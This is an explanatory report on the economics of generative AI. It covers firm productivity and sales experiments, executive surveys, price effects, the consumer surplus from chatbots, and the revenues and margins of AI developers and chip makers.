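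Even the productivity gain may not be typical. *Artificial intelligence and firm level productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the average gain from adopting AI was small, delayed and short-lived. Firms that used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing or administration, had larger and more lasting gains. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption, in both Europe and the United States, but does not claim that AI was the cause.

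### Higher sales at an online retailer

The most reliable evidence on sales comes from the randomised experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large online platform with customers in more than 100 countries tested generative AI in seven parts of its business.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | Sales +16.3% |
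| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | Sales +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | Sales +2.1% |
| Writing personalised phone notifications | Standard messages | No clear effect on sales |
| Rewriting titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | No clear effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Sellers and a few outsourced workers | Success rate +15% |
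| Translating support chats | Help in English | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The last two results come from the company's own analysts, who did not report whether chance could explain them.

AI helped most where the company had been offering little or nothing, so a firm that already provides good customer service and product descriptions has less to gain. The chatbot's 16.3 percent gain is relative to offering customers no help. Customers spent 11.5 percent more with a chatbot that could pass them on to a person than with human agents, though the evidence for this is weaker. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5 percent for products whose English descriptions had been missing or shorter than 50 words, and had no significant effect for the rest.

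The researchers add up the four uses with positive estimates and get $4.63 to $5.18 in extra sales per consumer a year. This is probably too high for a typical customer. More than half, $2.63, comes from better search, which the company tested only in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages that its old system had served badly. Another $1.31 to $1.64 comes from the chatbot, on the assumption that the average customer asks a question before buying about once every two months.

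The $5 is also sales, not profit. Suppose, for illustration, that the platform keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar after paying for goods and delivery, and that building and running the AI costs 30 cents per customer. The platform then earns $1 per customer before AI costs and 70 cents after them. The actual running costs could be substantial. The company's systems sent over 50 million requests a day to AI models in mid-2024 and more than a billion a day a year later, when it had over 60 uses for them.

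Prices were the same for customers with and without AI, so the experiments cannot show whether the company would later share its gain through lower prices. The experiments also counted only what people spent on this one platform. Someone who buys a lamp there with the chatbot's help might otherwise have bought one from another shop, in which case the platform's gain is a rival's loss, or from the same platform a week later, in which case the platform has gained almost nothing. The researchers note that stronger competition could shrink the gains once the whole industry uses AI.

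The payment disputes are an even clearer case of money moving from one party to another. When a customer asks their bank to reverse a payment and the seller successfully contests it, the seller keeps money that the customer would have got back. This is fair if the customer's claim was false, but the seller's extra revenue still does not come from producing more or better goods.

### What executives report

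Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 financial executives at US firms how much AI had changed their firms' results that year and what they expected for 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). Large firms here are those with at least 500 employees.

| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, expected in 2026 | Large firms, expected in 2026 |
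|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.7% | +2.1% | +3.0% | +3.1% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.0% | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.1% | −0.7% |

The executives' answers about revenue and employment imply that revenue per worker rose by an average of 0.6 percent in 2025 and that they expected a rise of 1.8 percent in 2026. But when asked directly about output per worker, they reported gains two to three times as large for 2025.

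Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mainly a delay, because firms spend the first years learning to use a new technology and better products take time to bring in money. They point out that the gains in output per worker reported for 2025 are close to the revenue gains expected for 2026. However, the same executives supplied both numbers, so the match shows only that they expect the revenue to come later.

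The difference could also mean that someone other than the firm captured part of the gain. At the translation agency, output per worker rose by 5 percent but revenue per worker rose by only 2.9 percent, because customers got lower prices. Executives may also overestimate output, as the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed.

Part of the difference may come from how the survey recorded answers. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5 percent" as 3 percent and "little to no change" as zero. A firm whose revenue rose by 0.8 percent and output per worker by 1.2 percent could appear in the data as zero and 3 percent. The researchers got similar results when they converted the answers in other ways, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

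Revenue per worker grew more at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers. Firms that invested to cut labour costs did no better than others. This fits the retail experiments, and here too it is unclear how much of the extra revenue came from competitors.

Unlike in the European study, extra capital explains only about 15 percent of the gain these American firms expected. As Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues explain in *AI, productivity, and work*, most of the firms pay for AI by subscription and let technology companies build the data centres. They avoid a large investment but have to keep paying subscription fees.

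Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over three years. These responses are compatible with a small average gain. If the other 11 percent had all reported a 5 percent gain, the average would be 0.55 percent.

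These executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent. About half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives expected a larger gain of 2.25 percent.

Executives' forecasts about AI have been wrong before. About twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce in McKinsey's 2025 survey as reported a year later that it had (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

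The same McKinsey report is one of the few sources on profit. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those who used AI in their jobs, 80 percent said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share had hardly changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI widely. About 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. McKinsey advises companies on AI. The figures are respondents' judgements, not audited accounts, and employees who don't manage anyone may have little idea how AI has affected operating profit.

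### How a gain disappears before it becomes profit

Other firms can have bottlenecks like the one software teams have in code review. Suppose an insurer has 10 clerks who each prepare 10 claims a day and 10 managers who each approve 10. AI lets each clerk prepare 12, but the managers can still approve only 100 in total, so the insurer gains nothing and 20 claims a day pile up. If it retrains one clerk to approve claims, the remaining nine prepare 108 and the 11 approvers can handle them all. The department then completes 8 percent more claims than before, although AI raised each clerk's output by 20 percent. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the respondents reporting the largest profits from AI were more likely to have redesigned their workflows, though well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at profiting from AI.

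Firms have to pay to set up AI and train people to use it before they gain anything. Costs that don't depend on the number of users are higher per employee at small firms. If connecting an assistant to a firm's records costs $50,000, that is $100 per employee at a firm of 500 and $2,500 at a firm of 20. Smaller firms in the American survey planned to spend more on AI per employee in 2026, a median of $357 compared with $258 at large firms.

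Even modest spending on AI can use up a small gain. Suppose a small firm has revenue of $200,000 per employee and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after costs other than AI. A gain of 0.6 percent, the average for 2025, adds $1,200 in revenue and $360 in profit, just enough to cover the $357 spent on AI. The 1.6 percent gain that small firms expected for 2026 would add $960 in profit, leaving about $600 after AI spending. In the McKinsey survey, about a fifth of respondents said that the operating costs of AI, including usage fees, had limited how much their organisation used it.

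Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Such a firm saves the price of the software, minus the cost of building and maintaining a replacement. The software company loses a sale, so the two firms' combined gain is smaller than the buyer's savings.

Competition can eliminate whatever gain the firm has left. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 on set-up and training to save $40,000 a year in labour, and pays $10,000 a year in AI fees. It loses $30,000 in the first year and gains $30,000 in the second, so it breaks even after two years. If its rivals have the same tool by the third year and competition forces prices down by the full net saving, the firm makes no lasting profit from AI. It may still have to keep paying for the tool, because its costs would otherwise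 be higher than its rivals'.

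## What do consumers gain?

Consumers can gain from AI when firms that use it cut prices or improve their products. They can also gain by using chatbots themselves, often for free. There is little evidence on prices. Prices rose more slowly in 2022 and 2023 in the US industries that use AI most, but generative AI was probably not the cause. One estimate, based on a survey of chatbot users, puts the value of these tools at $172 billion a year in the United States, with most of that coming from a minority who place a very high dollar value on them.

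### Prices where firms use AI most

Highfill and Samuels work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. They compared price growth in 61 private industries between 1997 and 2023. They used Census survey data to measure AI use in 19 broad sectors and counted industries in the top quarter as AI-intensive, which put 11 industries in that group and 50 in the other.

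| Average price growth a year | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |
| Difference | −1.0 points | −3.3 points | −2.3 points |

The estimated effect, shown at the bottom right, is 2.3 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.4. Prices in AI-intensive industries rose faster than they had before 2022, but their growth rate increased less than in other industries.

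At the same time, workers' share of the value of output fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries and rose by 0.2 points a year in the others. The capital share rose by 0.9 points a year in AI-intensive industries, compared with 0.1 points elsewhere.

Highfill and Samuels estimated how much each input price contributed to the 2.3-point gap. By the accounting identity, the rest of the gap is due to TFP growth.

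| Source of the gap | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Pay | −1.13 |
| Returns to capital (not statistically significant) | +0.98 |
| Energy, materials and services | −0.01 |
| Faster TFP growth (the remainder) | −2.12 |
| Total | −2.28 |

On these figures, customers received slightly more than the whole productivity gain, while the slower growth in pay roughly matched the extra return to capital. BEA's *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, a summary for general readers, links the slower price growth especially to labour and materials costs. But higher returns to capital offset most of those savings, so TFP accounts for nearly all of the gap in price growth. About two fifths of the TFP difference came from the other industries, where TFP went from growing by about 0.5 percent a year to falling by about 0.4 percent.

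### Why AI may not explain the slower price growth

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so firms could not have used it for almost half of the two years. Highfill and Samuels repeated the comparison using each industry's AI use in 2018 and found a similar gap of 2.4 points, which they describe as a result for early adopters. No firm was using a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2018, so the gap probably reflects older kinds of AI or other features of these industries.

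The aftermath of the pandemic probably explains part of the gap. Employers short of staff raised pay quickly in low-paid jobs, which would have pushed up prices more in restaurants than in software firms even without AI. In the other industries, the pay of workers without a bachelor's degree added 0.5 points a year to price growth before 2022 and 1.2 points in 2022 and 2023. In AI-intensive industries, it added about 0.2 points in both periods. Those industries employ few such workers. Before 2022, these workers' pay made up 9 percent of the value of output there, compared with 19 percent elsewhere.

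The study also gives every industry equal weight, regardless of size. It covers all producer prices, including those charged to other businesses, which may not pass savings on to households. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim.

### European firms that expect to charge more

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses a December 2025 European Central Bank survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70 percent use AI, but only 7 percent call their use significant. Firms with significant use expected to raise their selling prices over the next 12 months by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users of similar size in the same sector and country. Firms with infrequent or moderate use had much the same price expectations as non-users.

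Rising wages or input costs probably don't explain the difference, because significant users expected these to grow about as fast as non-users did. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the firms may be passing on the cost of AI, charging for better products or taking advantage of a stronger market position. Customers still gain if a product improves by 2 percent and its price rises by an extra 0.85 percent, but they lose if the firm charges more only because it has more market power. The survey cannot distinguish these cases. Significant users were 17 percentage points more likely to expect higher sales in the next three months, so some may be growing firms that would have raised their prices without AI.

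The European answers are compatible with the American data, because an industry's prices can rise more slowly even if its heaviest AI users charge more than their rivals. The European figures are also expectations, and some firms may not manage to charge what they plan.

Neither study covers all the benefits to customers. Shoppers who got answers from a retailer's chatbot and support customers whose chats became shorter may have gained even if prices did not change.

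### What would people accept to give up AI?

A free chatbot has no price to compare with its value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, therefore measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment a person would accept to give up something they have. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American adults who had used generative AI whether they would go without tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven options between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no.

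The amount people would accept to give up a chatbot should already account for any subscription fee. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that people who give up a product also save its price. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $50 a month to them should therefore accept $30 a month to give it up, which is their consumer surplus.

A person's yes or no to one offer shows only whether their smallest acceptable payment is above or below that amount, but answers from many people at different amounts can be combined into a demand curve. Slides by Collis show the answers behind an earlier version of the estimate. The table's last column shows how much each range of offers adds to the average value, assuming that the share of people who accept changes linearly between offers.

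| Monthly offer | Users who would rather keep AI | Added to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.80 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.10 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.90 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.80 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.60 |

For offers between $150 and $400, for example, an average of about 20 percent of users would keep AI, so this range contributes about 20 percent of $250, or $50. The column adds up to $98 a month, the average on the slides. Half of that total comes from the last row, although almost half of users would have given up AI for one dollar.

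For the 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, which can be written as

share who keep AI at offer p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and β measures how quickly acceptance increases as the offer rises. The average is the area under the curve from $0 to $500. Multiplying it by 12 months and by the number of users gives the total.

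| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The number of users comes from separate survey research by Bick and colleagues. According to Nguyen, the total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The growth since March came from additional users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

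### A few users account for most of the value

Twelve percent of the people offered $500 to give up AI for a month refused. Even if AI is worth exactly $500 a month to each of them, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. The published median and average imply a curve with a β of about 0.41. On that curve, 29 percent of users would refuse $100 a month, and these users account for more than nine tenths of the total value. If every user valued AI at the median of $11.48, the total would be about $16 billion.

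The average is the right figure for calculating a total, since a few people can gain a great deal. But it depends heavily on the part of the curve with the least data. The curve that matches the published figures implies that about 18 percent of people would refuse $500, whereas 12 percent did, so it may overstate how many people value AI that highly.

How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else in the survey. The median value for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for otherwise similar infrequent users. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. If AI users on Prolific use AI more than other AI users do, multiplying their average value by 115 million overstates the total. A quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription, which may be a sign of heavier use.

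Nobody in the survey received the money or had to give up AI, so people may have refused offers they would have accepted if the money had been real. Any exaggeration was probably similar in both years, so it matters less for the trend. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider willingness to accept the right measure for something people already have, but it is a poor guide to what sellers could charge.

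Other features of the survey make the estimate too low. It counts at most $500 of value per person and leaves out users over 64. Losing AI for a year might be more than 12 times as bad as losing it for a month. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other products.

### What happened when people were paid to stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used real payments. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. About half, chosen at random, had to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Of the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81 percent kept to the agreement.

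Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw other people in person more often. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their working time, mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

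AI may therefore have a social downside that people overlook when they decide how much money they would need to give it up. If so, willingness to accept overstates how much better off AI makes them. But the trial left out everyone who would have refused $40 a week (about $170 a month), and they account for most of the $172 billion. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent), which could have affected the comparison.

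### Does AI save time at home?

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers instead of surveys. The records come from Comscore, which gives households free software and other rewards for letting it track their browsing. The researchers used a language model to classify websites as productive, such as those for education, job search and shopping, or leisure, such as social media and games. Some sites, such as YouTube, counted as mixed.

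Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could mislead. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT and also spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore gave each household a score based on its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households scored higher if they spent more time on sites that a chatbot could largely replace. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in almost 43,000 households with different scores.

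Households with a score one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference, leisure browsing among the extra users rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 18.5 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change.

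The data exclude phone use. If high-scoring households also used ChatGPT more on their phones, the true difference in use is more than 2.5 points, and the estimated effect per user is too large.

Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and people spent the saved time on leisure. Household browsing records support the first claim. In the half-hour periods around their ChatGPT use, households spent 80 percent of their time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Users also spent a smaller share of their browsing time on search engines and news sites.

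The second part is harder to accept, because total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level. If people had only moved saved time from productive sites to leisure sites, the total would have stayed the same. The extra leisure browsing must have replaced something outside the data, such as television, phone use or sleep.

The researchers estimate that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76 to 176 percent more efficient. They inferred this from a model, because the browsing data do not show what people got done. People who spend more time online usually do more of both productive and leisure browsing. Given the rise in leisure browsing, the model predicts that productive browsing should have risen to about 2.8 times its earlier level. It stayed the same, and the researchers attribute the difference to efficiency. If they overestimated the rise in leisure browsing, they also overestimated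 the efficiency gain.

### Richer and younger households use AI more

The browsing data are more reliable for showing who uses ChatGPT. The table shows the share of households that had ever used it on a home computer.

| Households | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |

The gap in use between high-income and low-income households widened from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, and the gap between younger and older households widened from 7.8 to 13.5. But use grew faster in percentage terms among low-income households, whose rate rose from 59 to 66 percent of the high-income rate. The age gap did not narrow in relative terms.

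In their survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that neither income nor a college degree made a significant difference to how much existing users valued AI, once they accounted for how people used it. Older users valued it slightly more than younger ones. Low-income and older people therefore seem to miss out mainly because fewer of them use AI, and free access to a chatbot may not change that if they don't know what to do with it.

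### Do consumers capture most of the gain?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the welfare gains from AI tools. They compare the $172 billion in consumer surplus with $14.2 billion in revenue, which would give users 92 percent of the combined total. Collis's slides put the users' share at about 93 percent for 2024, based on $97 billion in consumer surplus and roughly $7 billion in US revenue.

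The paper describes the $14.2 billion as worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. Its source is a July 2025 forecast of all end-user spending on generative AI models (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's announcement does not limit this to consumers and discusses spending by organisations. The figure is also out of date. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on these models would grow by 117 percent that year, and its other figures imply a total of about $28 billion.

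Using $28 billion instead of $14.2 billion lowers the users' share only to 86 percent. If people had exaggerated the value of AI threefold, American users' surplus would still be about $57 billion, twice the estimated worldwide spending. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that users get more value from AI tools than they pay for them.

Revenue does not show how users and sellers divide the gain, because it is not profit. A seller that spends $12 to provide a service it sells for $10 loses $2, and its investors are paying for part of the customer's surplus. Users could lose that part if investors stop covering the losses.

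People also gain some of the $172 billion as workers. Nearly half of the respondents (48.6 percent) used AI for their jobs, and the question did not exclude that use. Their answers could include the value of easier work or a longer break, so adding the $172 billion to the value of time saved at work would count some benefits twice. Blank and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that 69 percent of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT are unrelated to work. If value were proportional to the number of messages, about $119 billion would come from private use, but a message that helps someone keep a job may be worth far more than a request for a recipe.

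People may also value AI because others have it. A job applicant might refuse $200 to go without AI for a month because competing applicants would still be using it. If nobody had AI, the applicant might be no worse off. The survey measures how much people would need to be paid to give up AI while others keep it, so adding up those amounts can overstate what users gain as a group.

The share of the surplus that users keep depends on what sellers can charge. Taken at face value, the survey answers imply that charging everyone an extra $20 a month would cost users only about $15 billion a year, because those who value AI most would pay it and still gain far more than they paid. A seller with no rivals could charge $500 a month, keep 12 percent of users and collect $83 billion a year. But people would probably pay less for AI than they say they would need to be paid to give it up, and a company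 that charged $500 today would lose customers to other chatbots.

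## How much goes to the companies that sell AI?

AI companies now have large revenues but have kept little as profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion, but both made operating losses. NVIDIA, which makes chips for AI data centres, earned an operating profit of $77.5 billion in almost the same three months.

### What innovators kept in the past

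The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations as Schumpeterian profits, which are profits beyond the normal return on their capital. Most of the remaining value went to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus used data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the benefit, and judged that these profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year. The benefit to everyone else lasts much longer, so innovators' share of the total is well below 7 percent. A simplified version of the calculation is

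share = α × r / (r + λ)

Here α is the share the innovator keeps at first, λ is the rate at which its profit shrinks, and r is the interest rate that converts future money into today's value. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever and r is 9 percent, a rate chosen here because it reproduces Nordhaus's result. The savings are worth $1,111 today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year and is worth $24 today, or 2.2 percent of the savings.

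AI companies could capture more than this average because few companies have the data, computing power and expertise to train the best AI models. The average includes many innovations that rivals could copy cheaply. Nordhaus's data also combine all businesses, so they don't separate the profits of firms that sell a technology from those of firms that use it.

But AI companies could lose their advantage faster. Suppose an AI company at first keeps half the value of an improvement, and its profit from that improvement then halves every eight months. With the same interest rate, it captures only about 4 percent of the improvement's total value. A company that keeps releasing better models would earn this share on each improvement, so its profits could be very large even if its share stayed small.

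### Where the revenue goes

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The table combines these figures with the computing and staff costs in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

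| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |
| Matching employees' donations | $2.0 billion | 12 cents |
| Staff | $1.7 billion | 10 cents |
| Other costs (the remainder) | $3.9 billion | 23 cents |
| Operating loss | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |

The other costs probably include payments to cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, because Anthropic counts those sales as its own revenue.

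Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result, which leaves out the donations and the $1.1 billion of staff pay given as shares. By this measure it made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. The adjusted figure is useful for judging whether customers cover the cost of the computing they use. But pay in shares transfers value from a company's owners to its employees, so any account of who captures the money should include it.

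OpenAI's finances are weaker. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to press reports that Dina (2026) summarises in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adding the $2.6 billion of share-based pay reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Excluding that pay, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners.

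A company captures surplus only if it has revenue left after paying its suppliers and staff and giving its investors a normal return. Neither company did in the third quarter. However, their accounts treat the cost of training future models as a current expense, so if those models turn out to be profitable, today's results understate what the companies will eventually capture.

The two companies' revenue for this quarter alone nearly equals the $28 billion that Gartner's figures implied for worldwide spending on generative AI models in all of 2026. Sellers' revenue is therefore much larger than the figure used in the comparison with consumer surplus. But that comparison covered individual users, and much of this revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI's president said business customers now provide more than half of the company's revenue, according to 金融界.

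Computing costs are also growing quickly. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year now. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

### How much do chip makers earn?

NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Of each dollar of revenue, about 25 cents covered the cost of its products, 8 cents went on operating expenses, and the remaining 67 cents was operating profit. Its prices were therefore about four times its average production cost. After tax and other items, its net profit was $65.3 billion.

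Some of the fee that a firm pays for AI becomes profit for chip makers. At Anthropic's ratios, about $35 of the support centre's $60 hourly fee would go on computing. If half of that paid for NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA would keep nearly $12 as operating profit, while the AI company would lose $2.

Much of what chip makers earn does not come from productivity gains anyone has made yet. NVIDIA's revenue was more than four times that of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Cloud companies and other AI developers also buy its chips, and many buyers are building data centres for demand they expect later. If that demand doesn't appear, NVIDIA will still have its profit, and the investors who paid for the data centres will bear the loss.

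Some suppliers have accepted part of this risk. Broadcom, another chip company, will sell chips to a new company that leases them to Anthropic. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone will fund the new company. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, Dina reports. Broadcom's profit on those chips therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic's customers keep paying.

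Competition could reduce chip makers' share, but it has not yet done so at NVIDIA. Its gross margin (the part of revenue left after production costs) was 74.8 percent, slightly higher than a year earlier.

### What keeps AI prices down?

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. The rate varies a lot by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

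Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. In 2025, the best ones that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A company that stops improving its model will therefore soon face much cheaper competitors.

Suppose a contract review by the best model is worth $10 to a law firm. An open model's review is worth $8 to the firm and costs $1, which leaves the firm $7 better off. The firm will therefore pay at most $3 for the best model's review. If a newer open model's review is worth $9.50 at the same price, that limit falls to $1.50. The leading seller can charge for how much better its model is than the alternatives, but not for the full value of the review.

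*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how this market works. It covers businesses and developers who pay by the token to send requests from their software to AI models. The data come mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among hundreds of models, with additional records from Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

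The number of companies and groups creating models on OpenRouter roughly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. The number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models, so they had to compete on price and speed. Prices for models as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the leading model usually stayed in the lead for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point during the year. No model led in every kind of work. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play often chose much less capable ones. Sellers of the best models therefore have little power over customers who don't need those models.

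Open models handled less than 30 percent of the tokens, even though they cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Customers apparently see differences that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or how well a model suits their task. A seller can charge more for these advantages even when a rival's model scores equally well.

The average price customers paid per token also stayed roughly constant, because they moved to better models as old ones became cheaper. This helps explain how AI companies' revenue can grow while the price of any given capability falls sharply. Nolan reports that new-model price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is only about 3 percent of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been.

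Customers can also use less AI. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, some organisations have cut back on Claude Code because of the cost.

### Are AI tools priced below cost?

AI companies may be keeping prices low to win customers, while investors cover the losses. OpenAI's results fit this view. With the same costs and usage, it would have had to more than double its prices in the third quarter to break even.

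An AI company can lose money even if it charges more for each answer than the answer costs to produce. Suppose a company earns $100 from paying customers and spends $60 on computing to serve them. It spends another $20 on people who use its chatbot for free and $80 on training its next model. It loses $60, even though its paying customers bring in $40 more than it spends on serving them. The company could make a $20 profit if it stopped training, but only until rivals released better models.

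There is less reason to think that Anthropic sells below cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue, in the first half of 2026. It also generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending. The profit figure excludes share-based pay, but it suggests that Anthropic's customers as a group pay enough to cover the computing behind the service.

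AI companies may also become profitable without raising prices, because the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter while it was cutting prices aggressively.

### Could sellers charge more once firms depend on them?

Investors expect AI companies to earn much more later. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. A 5 percent annual return on $1.8 trillion is $90 billion, which is more than Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Investors could be wrong, but they clearly don't expect competition to remove all the profit.

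The main argument for higher prices is that customers will find it hard to leave. A firm that builds its work around one company's model has to test a replacement, rewrite instructions and reconnect its software before it can switch. If switching costs $50,000 and the firm compares costs over two years, its current seller can charge up to $25,000 a year more than an equally good rival without losing the firm's business. That amount grows as the firm adds tasks that it would have to move.

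AI companies can charge a firm more than a competitive price only if the firm would find it hard to switch sellers or has too few good alternatives. Even a firm that could no longer operate without AI would pay a competitive price if it could easily change sellers.

Firms already seem to stay with one seller. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 percent of their requests to a single model. When Anthropic released new models in its Sonnet family, customers switched mainly from older Sonnet models rather than from competitors' models. These firms may be locked in, or they may prefer the model they use.

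Usage also responds only moderately to price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price increase reduces usage by slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. Revenue hardly changes, while the seller saves on computing, so a price increase could raise profits at first. But the estimate relies on day-to-day changes in what different companies charge to run the same model, so it leaves out the response of customers who need weeks or months to switch. Data from OpenRouter may also make the whole market look more competitive than it is, because the service is designed to make switching models easy.

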